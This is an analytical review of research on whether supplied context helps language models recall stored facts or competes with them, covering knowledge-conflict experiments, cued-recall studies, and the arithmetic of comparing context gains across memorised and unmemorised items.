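A model might still complete a passage by inference, despite the precautions against guessable answers. Gemma3-1B saw the same passages and passed the test for only 14% of the facts, so most passages don't make the answer obvious to a weak model. But a stronger model can infer more from the same hundred words, and these results can't show how much of the rise from 14% to 98% comes from better inference. Testing models on passages about invented bands and people would help measure this, because models could complete those only by inference.

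Evidence that cues help mainly with encoded facts has to come from cues other than the passages. A fact is defined as encoded if the model succeeds with the passage, so it would be circular to conclude that cues make encoded facts accessible because GPT-5 does better with the passage than without it.

Models are also more likely to store facts from Wikipedia than most other facts, because developers have good reason to include Wikipedia in their training data and other websites repeat much of it. The selection process further favoured well-documented facts by dropping any question for which a Google search turned up several possible answers. The 95–98% rate is therefore weak evidence about a company's internal records or a local newspaper's archive. A model stores nothing about words coined after its training ended, so context cannot help it recall them.

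### Text that a model writes for itself

Thinking provides a different kind of cue. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not know directly, and only 5–20% of the facts that it did not encode, as the access view predicts. In the strongest models, the figure for unencoded facts is based on very few facts (about 40 for Gemini-3-Pro). GPT-5-mini allows a fairer comparison because it failed to encode about 360 facts. With thinking, it recovered 19% of those, compared with 52% of the encoded facts that it did not know directly.

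Thinking is text that the model writes for itself, so this is only indirect evidence about supplied context. A paragraph from a user may be more or less relevant than the model's own thinking. But nothing new entered the prompt, so the gain can't have come from outside information that the model lacked.

Most of the thinking-trained models gave the right answer more reliably with thinking on, which should not happen if thinking only makes answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. Gemma3 models, which had no such training and were only instructed to reason step by step, became less reliable. Thinking might also help a model work the answer out from other facts, for example by recalling that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands. Calderon and colleagues think this is less likely for questions that need only one fact, but their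 data don't exclude it.

Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones. The gain was larger on rare facts because the model missed more of them without thinking. Thinking recovered about 55% of the rare facts it had missed and 73% of the popular ones.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined why reasoning helps. They gave 2,000 short factual questions to three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, sampled up to 100 answers to each question, and counted how often at least one was right. With reasoning on, the models found many correct answers that they almost never reached with it off. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, though the sample of complex questions was small.

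To separate the effect of length from that of content, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the more formulaic EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so length itself made a difference, up to about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a later part of the study, which suggests that filler accounts for much of the gain on a single attempt. Over many attempts, filler fell well short of real reasoning.

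The next experiment comes closer to ordinary supplied context. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, and removed any statements that repeated the question or gave either the correct answer or the model's own answer. They put the remaining facts in the prompt and ran the same model with reasoning off. The model did considerably better than with filler of similar length, and over many attempts the facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

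In one example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered Jitari Malla. With a list of the first nine kings in the prompt, it correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. With filler instead, it named the seventh king. The list did not contain the answer, and the model had produced every name on it.

I find this the best evidence for the second step of the argument, but the effect may not come from recall alone. The researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so a list could still mention the answer in some other connection, and the model could have picked it from the names there as a likely candidate.

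Recalled facts can also mislead. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact the model recalled along the way was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, attempts with false facts were still correct less often.

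### Hints from outside

A simple way to test a cue the model didn't write is to give it the beginning of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares 16 open models' results with and without the answer's first token. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the hint raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 83.0% to 92.2% and the 270M version's from 6.7% to 29.0%. The smaller model gained more points, but its gain equals 24% of the questions it had got wrong, compared with 54% for the larger one. For every model with at least 3 billion parameters, the figure was between 44% and 54%.

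The low figure for the smallest model fits the access view, since a hint helps little if the model has stored little. But the first token is also part of the answer, and may be a large part of a short one. It rules out most wrong answers, which helps a model that is guessing. A model with more general knowledge will make better guesses from the same hint, even if it was never trained on the particular fact.

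*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) partly separates these explanations. It tests whether a model can produce a word from its definition, and gives cues only for words that the model failed to produce in all 21 attempts. With a cue, the model produced some of these words. The paper also tests the same kind of cue for *pseudowords*, which are invented and so not stored, and for decoys, which are real words that don't fit the definition. The cues led the model to produce real words, including decoys, but almost never pseudowords.

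So the cue depends on the model having stored the word. It is less clear whether the model has also stored the link between the word and its definition. Someone solving a crossword can run through words that begin with the right letters and check each one against the clue, and the researchers accept that models may be doing the same. The cue would then help the model search its vocabulary, and the model might reach an answer it had never connected with that definition.

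Prompts can also help without hinting at the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary models with models trained to reason. On questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 23.7 points below its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The gap fell to 7.5 points when the prompt told the models to work through the hierarchy of codes step by step. These instructions contain a method but no medical facts, so they seem unlikely to fill a gap in knowledge. More general encouragement seems to do much less. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding a cue to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 points on one set of questions and 1.3 on another.

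### Cued recall in people

Psychologists distinguish free recall, in which people remember without help, from cued recall, in which they get a hint. Calderon and colleagues compare their results with two findings from research on human memory. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, people are sure they know a word but can't produce it, and they often find it by thinking about related things or where they first met it. People can also often predict that they will recognise an answer they can't recall. Similarly, the models succeed with reverse questions when given the options.

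The researchers don't claim that models remember as people do, and the parallel is incomplete. A person with a word on the tip of the tongue senses that they know it. The recall tests measure only whether a model's answers are right, so they don't show that models have anything similar. A model that could detect its own failures of recall could use them as a signal to think for longer.

Zhao (2023), in *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory*, gives the analogy a mathematical form. A Hopfield network is a simple model of associative memory that stores patterns and, given an incomplete one, returns the closest match. Zhao derives a version with the following update rule:

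u_new = softmax(γuZ)ΛᵀK

Here u is the pattern for the current query, Λ holds the context vectors, K is a matrix of learned weights that turns those vectors into the patterns Z = KᵀΛ, and γ is a scaling factor. The softmax turns the similarity between the query and each context pattern into a weight. The weights add up to one, so the result is an average of the context patterns, weighted towards those most like the query. One further linear step turns this into attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input.

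The equation supports the access view less than the title suggests. It averages patterns from the prompt, and the trained weights determine how the model compares them. It therefore describes how a model finds relevant material in its context but doesn't explain how a hint could bring out a fact stored in the parameters. Zhao's experiments are about choosing worked examples for grammar and medical questions, which differs from recalling single facts.

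### Turning recall on and off

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on invented facts, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. All the facts were written as statements such as "The capital of X is Y." The models could then complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly, but they never gave the right answer when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", even after four times as much training on the statements.

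A second model did better after earlier practice with other phrasings. It first saw a separate set of facts in five forms, including questions and short labels, and then received exactly the same training on the new facts as the first model. It answered the "- Capital of X:" prompts correctly 97.7% of the time, although neither stage of training had used that form. Practice helped even when it used wrong capitals, raising accuracy to 63.9%. The first model had learned the new facts just as well, so its lower accuracy came from difficulty retrieving them from that prompt.

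Jang and colleagues then traced the failure to what they call the *context state*, the numbers the model has computed at the last position before the answer. They ran the model on the failing prompt, stopped at an early layer, and swapped in the context state from the working prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap, from the failing prompt into the working one, cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Swapping in a random state of the same size did not restore accuracy.

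The swapped state did not have to contain information about the fact. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a question about currencies (94.6%). In this experiment, something other than the missing fact determined whether the model could recall what it had learned.

This supports the first step of the argument very strongly. It is weaker evidence about supplied context, because the failure depended on the last few words of the prompt. Placing an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt made no difference, and the main experiments did not test a related passage. The detailed results also come from a model with 410 million parameters, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60% of the "- Capital of X:" prompts correctly without any swap. In Calderon and colleagues' study, rewording a question had no significant effect on any of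 the 13 models, probably because their training had included questions in many forms. Frontier models clearly fail to recall some facts that they encode, but this mechanism is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Facts learned in one direction

Recall can also depend on the direction in which a model learned a fact. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from old experiments in which rats learned something that was of no use to them at the time. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty when they explored a maze and passed food and water on the way. When they were later put back hungry, they went straight to the food.

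The researchers argue that language models are poor at reversing relations they have stored. A model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught, but it may not be able to say who taught Aristotle. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 20,000 made-up relations between 1,000 entities. They also included the reverse of nearly all of these relations, which gave the models plenty of practice at reversing, but held out 200 reversals for the test. The models could recall the forward relations, and they could reverse a relation stated in the prompt. But they scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals when the prompt didn't state the forward relation.

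When Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant training text back into the prompt, the models answered the reverse questions well. A study that counted these facts as memorised because the model could complete the forward sentence would therefore find a large gain from context, where the gap-filling view implies almost none.

The context may have replaced the stored fact with a more usable version, rather than helped the model use the stored one. The sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" contains the answer to the reverse question, so a model can read it there without using its stored copy. The effect is also much weaker in large models trained on ordinary text, where many facts appear in both directions. GPT-5's accuracy on encoded facts fell by only 9 points when the questions were reversed.

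### Correct answers from insufficient passages

In everyday use, search programs often return passages that are relevant but incomplete, which allows one more test of this view. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify the passages for three sets of questions as sufficient or insufficient to answer them. With insufficient passages, leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. If cues help models recall what they store, some of these correct answers should come from such recall.

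Many of the correct answers that models gave from insufficient passages have a simpler explanation. Joren and colleagues think the models already knew most of them without a passage. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 48% of the HotpotQA set that way. Models still got some questions right from insufficient passages after the researchers removed those the models could answer without one, but there are several possible reasons. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. A passage may also clarify what an ambiguous question means. And Gemini mislabelled about 7% of the passages in a check against human labels, so some of the "insufficient" ones probably did contain the answer.

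Two of the reasons that Joren and colleagues list fit the access view. In one, the passage supplies part of a chain of facts and the model supplies the rest from memory, as with the actress in *Claudine's Return*. In the other, the passage contains a fragment from which the model can infer the answer. According to one passage, *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, and the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. In both cases, neither the context nor the stored knowledge is enough on its own. This is a looser kind of help than a hint that helps a model retrieve a stored name.

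Joren and colleagues illustrate these types but don't say how common each one is. A small check in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) gives a rough idea. For each dataset, the researchers read 25 examples where retrieval had led to a correct answer but an automatic checker judged that the passage probably did not support it. In about half, the checker was wrong and the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the model's answer or intermediate step was correct even though the passage did not directly support it.

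Human labels also make the effect look smaller. Joren and colleagues tested five models on 115 difficult questions that people had labelled. On the 52 questions where the passage was insufficient, the models answered between 8% and 23% correctly. That is at most 12 questions each, including any they could have answered without a passage.

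## The view that stored knowledge gets in the way of context

Context can also contradict what a model stores. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before the final will still answer "Argentina", and a user can try to correct it by adding the result to the prompt.

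On the competition view, context should help little on memorised items, because the stored answer interferes with the model's use of the supplied one. Context would do harm if the supplied text is wrong and replaces a correct answer.

The view covers two failures. A model that keeps answering "Argentina" is ignoring correct context, which lowers the rescue rate. A model can also abandon a correct answer because of bad context, which raises the harm rate. This second failure causes most of the harm from retrieval on popular questions. Well-learned knowledge should make the first failure more likely and the second less likely.

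Competition can therefore reduce the gain from truthful context only where the stored answer is wrong or out of date. If a study counts items as memorised because the model answered them correctly closed-book, truthful context agrees with the stored answer, so the two don't compete. Competition is more possible with a completion test, which can count items as memorised even when the model gets their meaning wrong, as Aya did for four in ten of the Korean idioms it could complete.

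### How the two answers combine

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied a simple knowledge conflict. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about what the capital of Poland is. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which gave nearly 63,000 prompts.

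A language model processes text in layers. At the position where the answer should begin, each layer adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score for every possible next token. Part of each layer's output comes from *attention heads*, small units that draw on earlier positions in the text. Some heads raise the score of "Warsaw" by retrieving what training has associated with "Poland", while others raise the score of "London" by copying it from the prompt.

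Because the outputs add up, so do their effects on the scores. Leaving out a final normalising step,

score(London) − score(Warsaw) = Σ (u_London − u_Warsaw) · c

Here c is the output of one component, such as a head, and the sum runs over all components. The model uses the vectors u_London and u_Warsaw to score the two words. Suppose a recall head contributes −3 to the difference, a copying head +2 and everything else nothing. The total is −1, so the model answers "Warsaw". Multiplying the recall head's output by −0.7 changes its contribution to +2.1 and the total to +4.1, so the answer becomes "London".

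Yu and colleagues made this change in Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads. They used 200 prompts to find the head with the strongest effect on memorised answers and multiplied its output by −0.7. Across the full set of prompts, the model then gave the false capital 86% of the time, up from 26%, and the true one 4% of the time, down from 43%. Pushing the model towards its stored answers was harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of true capitals only to 50%, perhaps because other parts of the model also store facts.

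The head seems to be specific to geography. The words it promotes most strongly are largely place-related, and the same intervention failed on false statements about other subjects, such as the claim that Google developed the Apple A5 chip. On those statements, the model gave both true and false answers less often and invalid ones more often. The experiment shows that recall and copying can contribute separately to an answer, but not that models have a general switch between memory and context.

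Pythia's training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could also count how often it mentions each country and city. The model was more likely to give the true capital of a frequently mentioned country. It was less likely to adopt a prominent false capital, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir. As model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the models gave more true capitals, first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

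### The capitals test on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and roughly 1,900 about athletes' sports, authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages.

Larger models still tended to give more memorised answers. The rank correlation between a model's parameter count and its share of memorised answers was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for four of the five other subjects. However, part of this correlation comes from facts that small models don't know. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so when they adopted a false author, no stored answer competed with it. Capitals are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled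 85% or more of them when the prompt didn't contradict the answer.

The effect of frequency was less consistent. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the true capital clearly more often for countries whose names are more common in ordinary text. Pythia-12B gave it 11% of the time for the tenth of countries with the rarest names and 75% for the tenth with the most common names. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare capitals so well that frequency stops mattering. Alternatively, their word counts may not match the models' training data, which the researchers could not inspect.

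A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the true capital less than 3% of the time in every frequency group, which leaves almost no room for a trend. Qwen3-Base-14B, the version without post-training, is more informative because it gave the true capital 21–32% of the time, and it showed no trend either.

Qwen3-14B's low figure depends on the wording of the question, so it may not show that the model relies almost completely on context. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the true capital in 95% of cases. Without "Of course", it did so in 71%, and with the original question it never did. The paper's abstract puts the largest effect of phrasing at 80 percentage points, but its detailed results include this 95-point shift. The stored fact and the false statement stayed the same throughout, so a result from one wording is a poor measure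 of how strongly a model favours its stored knowledge.

Other changes to the prompt also had large effects:

- A passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to adopt it. Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%.
- Repeating the false statement once raised its adoption to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.
- A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised adoption from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 39 points in the smallest Ministral base model.
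- Changing "is London" to "is not London" should remove the conflict. Pythia-12B's preference for the named city fell from 51% to 9%, but Pythia-160M still chose it 97% of the time.

The smallest model's response to "not" suggests that it copies the city's name without using the meaning of the sentence. So when a model gives the answer in the supplied text, that is weak evidence that it has weighed the text against its stored knowledge.

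These models completed raw text, without the chat format that instruction-trained models normally receive, and could write only ten tokens, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Why studies disagree

Jeripity Venkata (2026) points out in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that two earlier studies seem to contradict each other. In the first, models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. In the second, they adopted the supplied answer about 96% of the time. The first study replaced a name in an existing passage whose other details still fitted the original answer. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

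Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have also compared results from different situations. A model may see only a false statement, or it may see the statement after giving its own answer. The task may also specify which source to use. To separate these, the study tested five chat models on 450 PopQA questions, which it divided into three equal groups by page views. The instruction to use stored knowledge was tested on 100 questions. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false statement:

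| Model | Statement only, least viewed | Statement only, most viewed | After own answer, least viewed | After own answer, most viewed | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
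| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When the prompt contained only the false statement and the question, four of the five models nearly always followed the statement, even for well-known subjects. The subject's popularity mattered much more once a model had given its own answer. But that answer was then in the prompt, so the false statement conflicted with other text there as well as with the knowledge in the model's parameters. This added conflict can't fully explain the effect of popularity, because the prompts for obscure subjects also included the model's earlier answer.

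Instructions mattered most. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false statement every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely followed it, but this instruction worked much less well with Llama and DeepSeek. Gemini's results show that a model's usual behaviour is not a measure of its knowledge, because Gemini followed the false statement almost regardless of popularity but could set it aside when told to.

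The study also distinguishes how often a fact appeared in the training data from how consistently it was stated there. It estimates frequency from page views and inconsistency from the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry. The two measures were uncorrelated (r = −0.002). More page views predicted more resistance to false statements, while the number of edits made no difference.

The finding about consistency is weak because the edit count covers the whole entry. For a question about who Rand Paul's father is, for example, the count includes every change to Rand Paul's entry. Earlier work on changing and disputed facts found that edits predicted resistance better than popularity did. PopQA mostly asks about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so it is poorly suited to detecting effects of inconsistent training text.

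The effect of popularity could also come from whether a model knows a fact at all, rather than how firmly it stores it. The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly closed-book, and they probably didn't know the answers to many of the obscure ones. When the prompt reminded Llama of its earlier answer, it followed the false statement on 83% of the questions it had got wrong closed-book and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

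### Knowledge that models stop using

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found that models often abandon answers they know when given context, which is evidence against the view that stored knowledge competes strongly with context. To build their benchmark, EchoQA, they asked each model questions and kept only the facts it answered correctly. They then added text that contradicted the fact, complemented it or was unrelated to it.

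When the text contradicted their own answer, few models apart from OpenAI's o1 kept that answer more than 10% of the time, although the instructions were to use their own knowledge as well as the text.

Complementary text is more revealing because it doesn't compete with the stored answer. One example asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born and supplies the sentence "Z-man was born on earth." The model only has to add that the earth is spherical. On scientific questions like this, most models did worse with the complementary text than with no text. Llama 3.1-70B chose the option "unknown" 24% of the time without the text and 63% with it. The researchers examined 200 questions that the model could answer only without the text. In 93.5% of them, it had relied on the supplied text and the answer options, and its responses stated that it lacked the necessary information.

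Irrelevant text had a similar effect. With it in the prompt, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for half of a set of factual questions it had previously answered correctly. This fell to 0.5% when it was told to state its own knowledge first, so it could still recall the answers with the text present. The models probably treated a passage as a cue to answer from it, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that they learned this during instruction training. Some of the apparent loss may also come from the screening, because the questions were multiple-choice and a few of the "known" facts were probably lucky guesses.

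The findings from EchoQA and the capitals experiments can both be right, because a model can follow false context most of the time and still follow it less often for familiar facts. How often context determines the answer depends heavily on the task, the wording and the plausibility of the text. Within a given set-up, however, models tend to keep familiar answers more often than unfamiliar ones. In EchoQA, too, models kept their own answers more often when the subject was popular.

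Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found both failures in the same models. They first identified each model's beliefs, then gave it passages that agreed with a belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If the belief was that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

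When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its stored knowledge than if the passage matched it. When it had to ignore the passage and use stored knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a matching passage to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Conflict barely affected its ability to copy a sentence from the passage, so the errors were not just a failure to find the relevant words. In the other two tasks, the source it was supposed to ignore still influenced its answers.

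### Familiar words with new meanings

Word meanings allow a different test of competition, because a speaker can give a word a new meaning but can't change a fact such as Poland's capital just by stating it. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) asked nine models to translate Mandarin sentences into English after redefining a familiar noun. For example, they told the models that *mǎnóng*, "programmer", means "apple". The 150 nouns came from five everyday categories and ranged from common to rare.

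The models used the new meaning alone in 75% of translations and the familiar meaning alone in 19%. They adopted new meanings for 71% of the most common words and 79% of the rarest. This difference is in the same direction as Pythia's with capitals, but much smaller. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues counted only cases where the model had translated the word as expected without the new definition.

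The rest of the sentence mattered more. Models adopted the new meaning 86% of the time when the sentence supported it, as when a "programmer" was ripe enough to eat, and 64% of the time when the sentence supported the familiar meaning. When both meanings came from the same category, so that either one fitted, models adopted the new one 80% of the time, which shows that they were not only doing so to make sense of odd sentences.

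Adopting the new meaning was sometimes correct, because most prompts presented the definition as a dictionary entry, a language game or a rule for a variety of Mandarin. The prompt that told models to ignore any new rule is a fairer test of unwanted influence, and they still used the new meaning 60% of the time. Replacing "means" with "may mean" lowered adoption across all prompts from 75% to 57%.

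Reasoning first had opposite effects on GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B. When told to ignore the new meaning, GPT-5.5 used it in 29% of cases without reasoning and in none with reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's overall use of the new meaning from 57% to 99% of trials, including nearly all trials where the prompt told it to ignore that meaning.

Larger models also used the new meanings more than smaller ones in all four model families that had two sizes, but in the capitals experiments, larger models favoured stored answers. The tasks differ enough to explain this. A definition followed by a request for a translation is a fairly clear instruction, and larger models may be better at following it. If a question follows a false statement about a capital, it is unclear whether the model should repeat the statement or correct it. Like popularity, model size has no fixed effect on how much a model relies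 on context.

### Relevant text and verbatim recall

Supplied text can also weaken recall without contradicting anything. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, gave three models the openings of 50,000 passages from web text and measured how likely the models were to reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly. They repeated the test with a document in front of the opening, either the most or the least similar of 67,655 documents from Wikipedia, medical abstracts and question-and-answer sites.

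A continuation counted as extractable if the model gave it a total log-probability above −16, or about one chance in nine million. Over 32 tokens, that is an average probability of about 61% per token. Very few passages met this threshold. In Llama-3-8B, 318 of the 50,000 did so in at least one condition when the opening was 32 tokens long.

Relevant documents often suppressed recall compared with irrelevant ones. With 32-token openings, the exact continuation was less likely after the relevant document for 61–70% of these passages, depending on the model. For the median passage in Llama-3-8B, it was about 29% as likely after the relevant document as after the irrelevant one. With 128-token openings, the difference almost disappeared, and in OLMo-2 the continuation was at least as likely after the relevant document for slightly more than half of the passages.

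Many passages remained extractable in every condition, and some became extractable only when a document was present. Satvaty and colleagues found that the passages whose status changed were mostly close to the cutoff, and concluded that context mainly affects weakly memorised text. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a passage near the cutoff needs only a small change in probability to cross it.

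A likely explanation is that a related document makes other continuations on the same subject more probable. This would be competition in a broad sense, but not the kind that would make a model answer a question wrongly, because a model can lose the exact wording of a passage and still give the fact in its own words.

### Conflict is not gain

Most of these experiments show whether context or stored knowledge determines the answer when the two disagree, but not how much truthful context helps. If a false statement makes a model replace the correct answer "Warsaw" with "London" in 80% of cases, we learn how often false context does harm, but not how many wrong capitals the model would correct after reading true statements. When the model keeps "Warsaw", ignoring the context doesn't make it less accurate.

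The few results with truthful context show little sign of interference. In EchoQA, text that repeated what a model already knew left its behaviour unchanged, although those items had no wrong answers to correct. As a check, Wu and colleagues supplied definitions that matched the words' usual meanings, and the share of translations containing an expected English word rose from 85.6% without a definition to 98.8% with one. Part of this gain may come from models switching between acceptable synonyms, since the scoring accepted only listed translations. The researchers report the result by model and prompt but not by word frequency, so it doesn't show whether definitions helped more with rarer words.

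Even when the context doesn't contradict what a model knows, the share of an answer attributed to the context doesn't measure how much the context helped. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 true statements about a Wikipedia topic and asked them to describe it. With 30 or more statements, about two thirds of the sentences the models wrote followed from the supplied text, and the researchers attributed the rest to stored knowledge. But the models may already have known some of what followed from the text.

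A direct test of the competition view would use questions the model answers wrongly on its own, vary how strongly it favors the wrong answer, and supply the right answer in context. The closest case in the later sections involves familiar Korean words with new meanings, which models have trouble adopting even when given a correct definition.

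## Is the larger gain more than room for improvement?

A model that answers 93% of questions correctly on its own can gain at most 7 points from context, while a model that answers 40% can gain 60. A larger gain on unmemorised items may therefore mean only that the model had more wrong answers to correct. To learn about stored knowledge from the difference in gains, we need to know how large that difference would be if context worked equally well on memorised and unmemorised items.

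### The same help, different gains

The context gain is G = r(1 − A0) − hA0, where r is the rescue rate, h the harm rate and A0 the closed-book accuracy. Collecting the terms in A0 gives

G = r − (r + h)A0.

So if r and h are the same for both groups,

gain difference = (r + h) × (A0 of memorised items − A0 of unmemorised items).

This is positive whenever the model starts out better on the memorised items, whatever the reason.

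In the idiom test by Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B chose the right meaning for 93.4% of memorised English idioms and 77.6% of unmemorised ones without a usage sentence. Suppose that a sentence corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones in both groups. These rates are invented for illustration. The gains are then

memorised: 0.6 − 0.62 × 0.934 = 0.021

unmemorised: 0.6 − 0.62 × 0.776 = 0.119

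or about 2.1 and 11.9 points. The unmemorised idioms gain nearly six times as much, although the sentence is equally likely to correct a wrong answer in either group.

With these rates, the gain reaches zero at a closed-book accuracy of r/(r + h), or 96.8%. Above that, context lowers accuracy, even though it is thirty times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that review their own answers. When most first answers are right, a low harm rate can cancel a much higher recovery rate.

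### Qwen's idioms against this baseline

The published figures allow a rough check of whether Qwen's gain difference is larger than its starting accuracies would produce. In each language, the average gain divided by the average error rate is the share of errors that the sentence removed. If the sentence removed the same share of errors on memorised and unmemorised idioms, the gain difference would be that share multiplied by the closed-book gap between the two groups. The actual difference can be estimated from the correlations between memorisation and gain, as in an earlier section for English.

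| Language | Closed-book gap (points) | Gain difference expected from the gap alone | Gain difference estimated from the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| German | 12.9 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Korean | 11.0 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| Turkish | 10.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

In every language except Chinese, the estimated difference is smaller than the expected one. The calculation assumes that the sentences never turned a right answer into a wrong one. If they did this to 2% of right answers, both figures would rise, but the same one would still be larger.

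Qwen's results give little support to the idea that a context sentence works better on an idiom the model has not memorised. If anything, the sentence seems to correct a larger share of the errors on memorised idioms. In Korean, both groups gained about 31 points, which would remove roughly 81% of the errors on memorised idioms and 63% of those on unmemorised ones. That would fit the view that context helps a model use what it stores, since an idiom the model can complete was probably in its training data. The difference could also come from the sentences themselves. Kim and colleagues note that most unmemorised idioms are relatively uncommon, and the dictionary sentences for uncommon idioms may be less helpful.

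These estimates could be off by several points because the closed-book gaps and the gains come from samples that only partly overlap. The gaps come from balanced samples of memorised and unmemorised idioms, and the gains come from idioms that have example sentences.

### No neutral scale

A common response to unequal starting points is to rescale the gain. Qwen's results in Turkish and English show how much depends on the scale:

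| | Turkish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a sentence | 37.3% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy with a sentence | 69.2% | 93.9% |
| Gain in points | 31.9 | 9.0 |
| Accuracy multiplied by | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Share of errors removed | 51% | 59% |

Turkish gains more on the first three measures and less on the last, which shows that the choice of scale can change which gain looks larger. But these figures are averages for whole languages, so they don't show how the gain differs between memorised and unmemorised idioms.

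Ratios are the least useful of these measures, because a model that starts at 25% accuracy can at most quadruple it, while one that starts at 50% can at most double it. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that passages multiplied small models' average accuracy on SQuAD, a reading dataset, by 4.4 at the smallest size, 3.2 at the middle size and 2.6 at the largest. The paper suggests that smaller models benefit more, but the larger models start with higher accuracy, so their ratios would tend to be smaller even if they used the passages just as well.

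The share of errors removed looks like the rescue rate, but it is a net figure. Dividing G by the error rate gives

G/(1 − A0) = r − hA0/(1 − A0).

The harm term grows quickly as closed-book accuracy approaches 100%. In the invented example above, where the rescue rate r is 60% for both groups, the net share of errors removed is 53% for unmemorised idioms and 32% for memorised ones. A reader who mistook these shares for rescue rates would wrongly conclude that context works better on unmemorised idioms.

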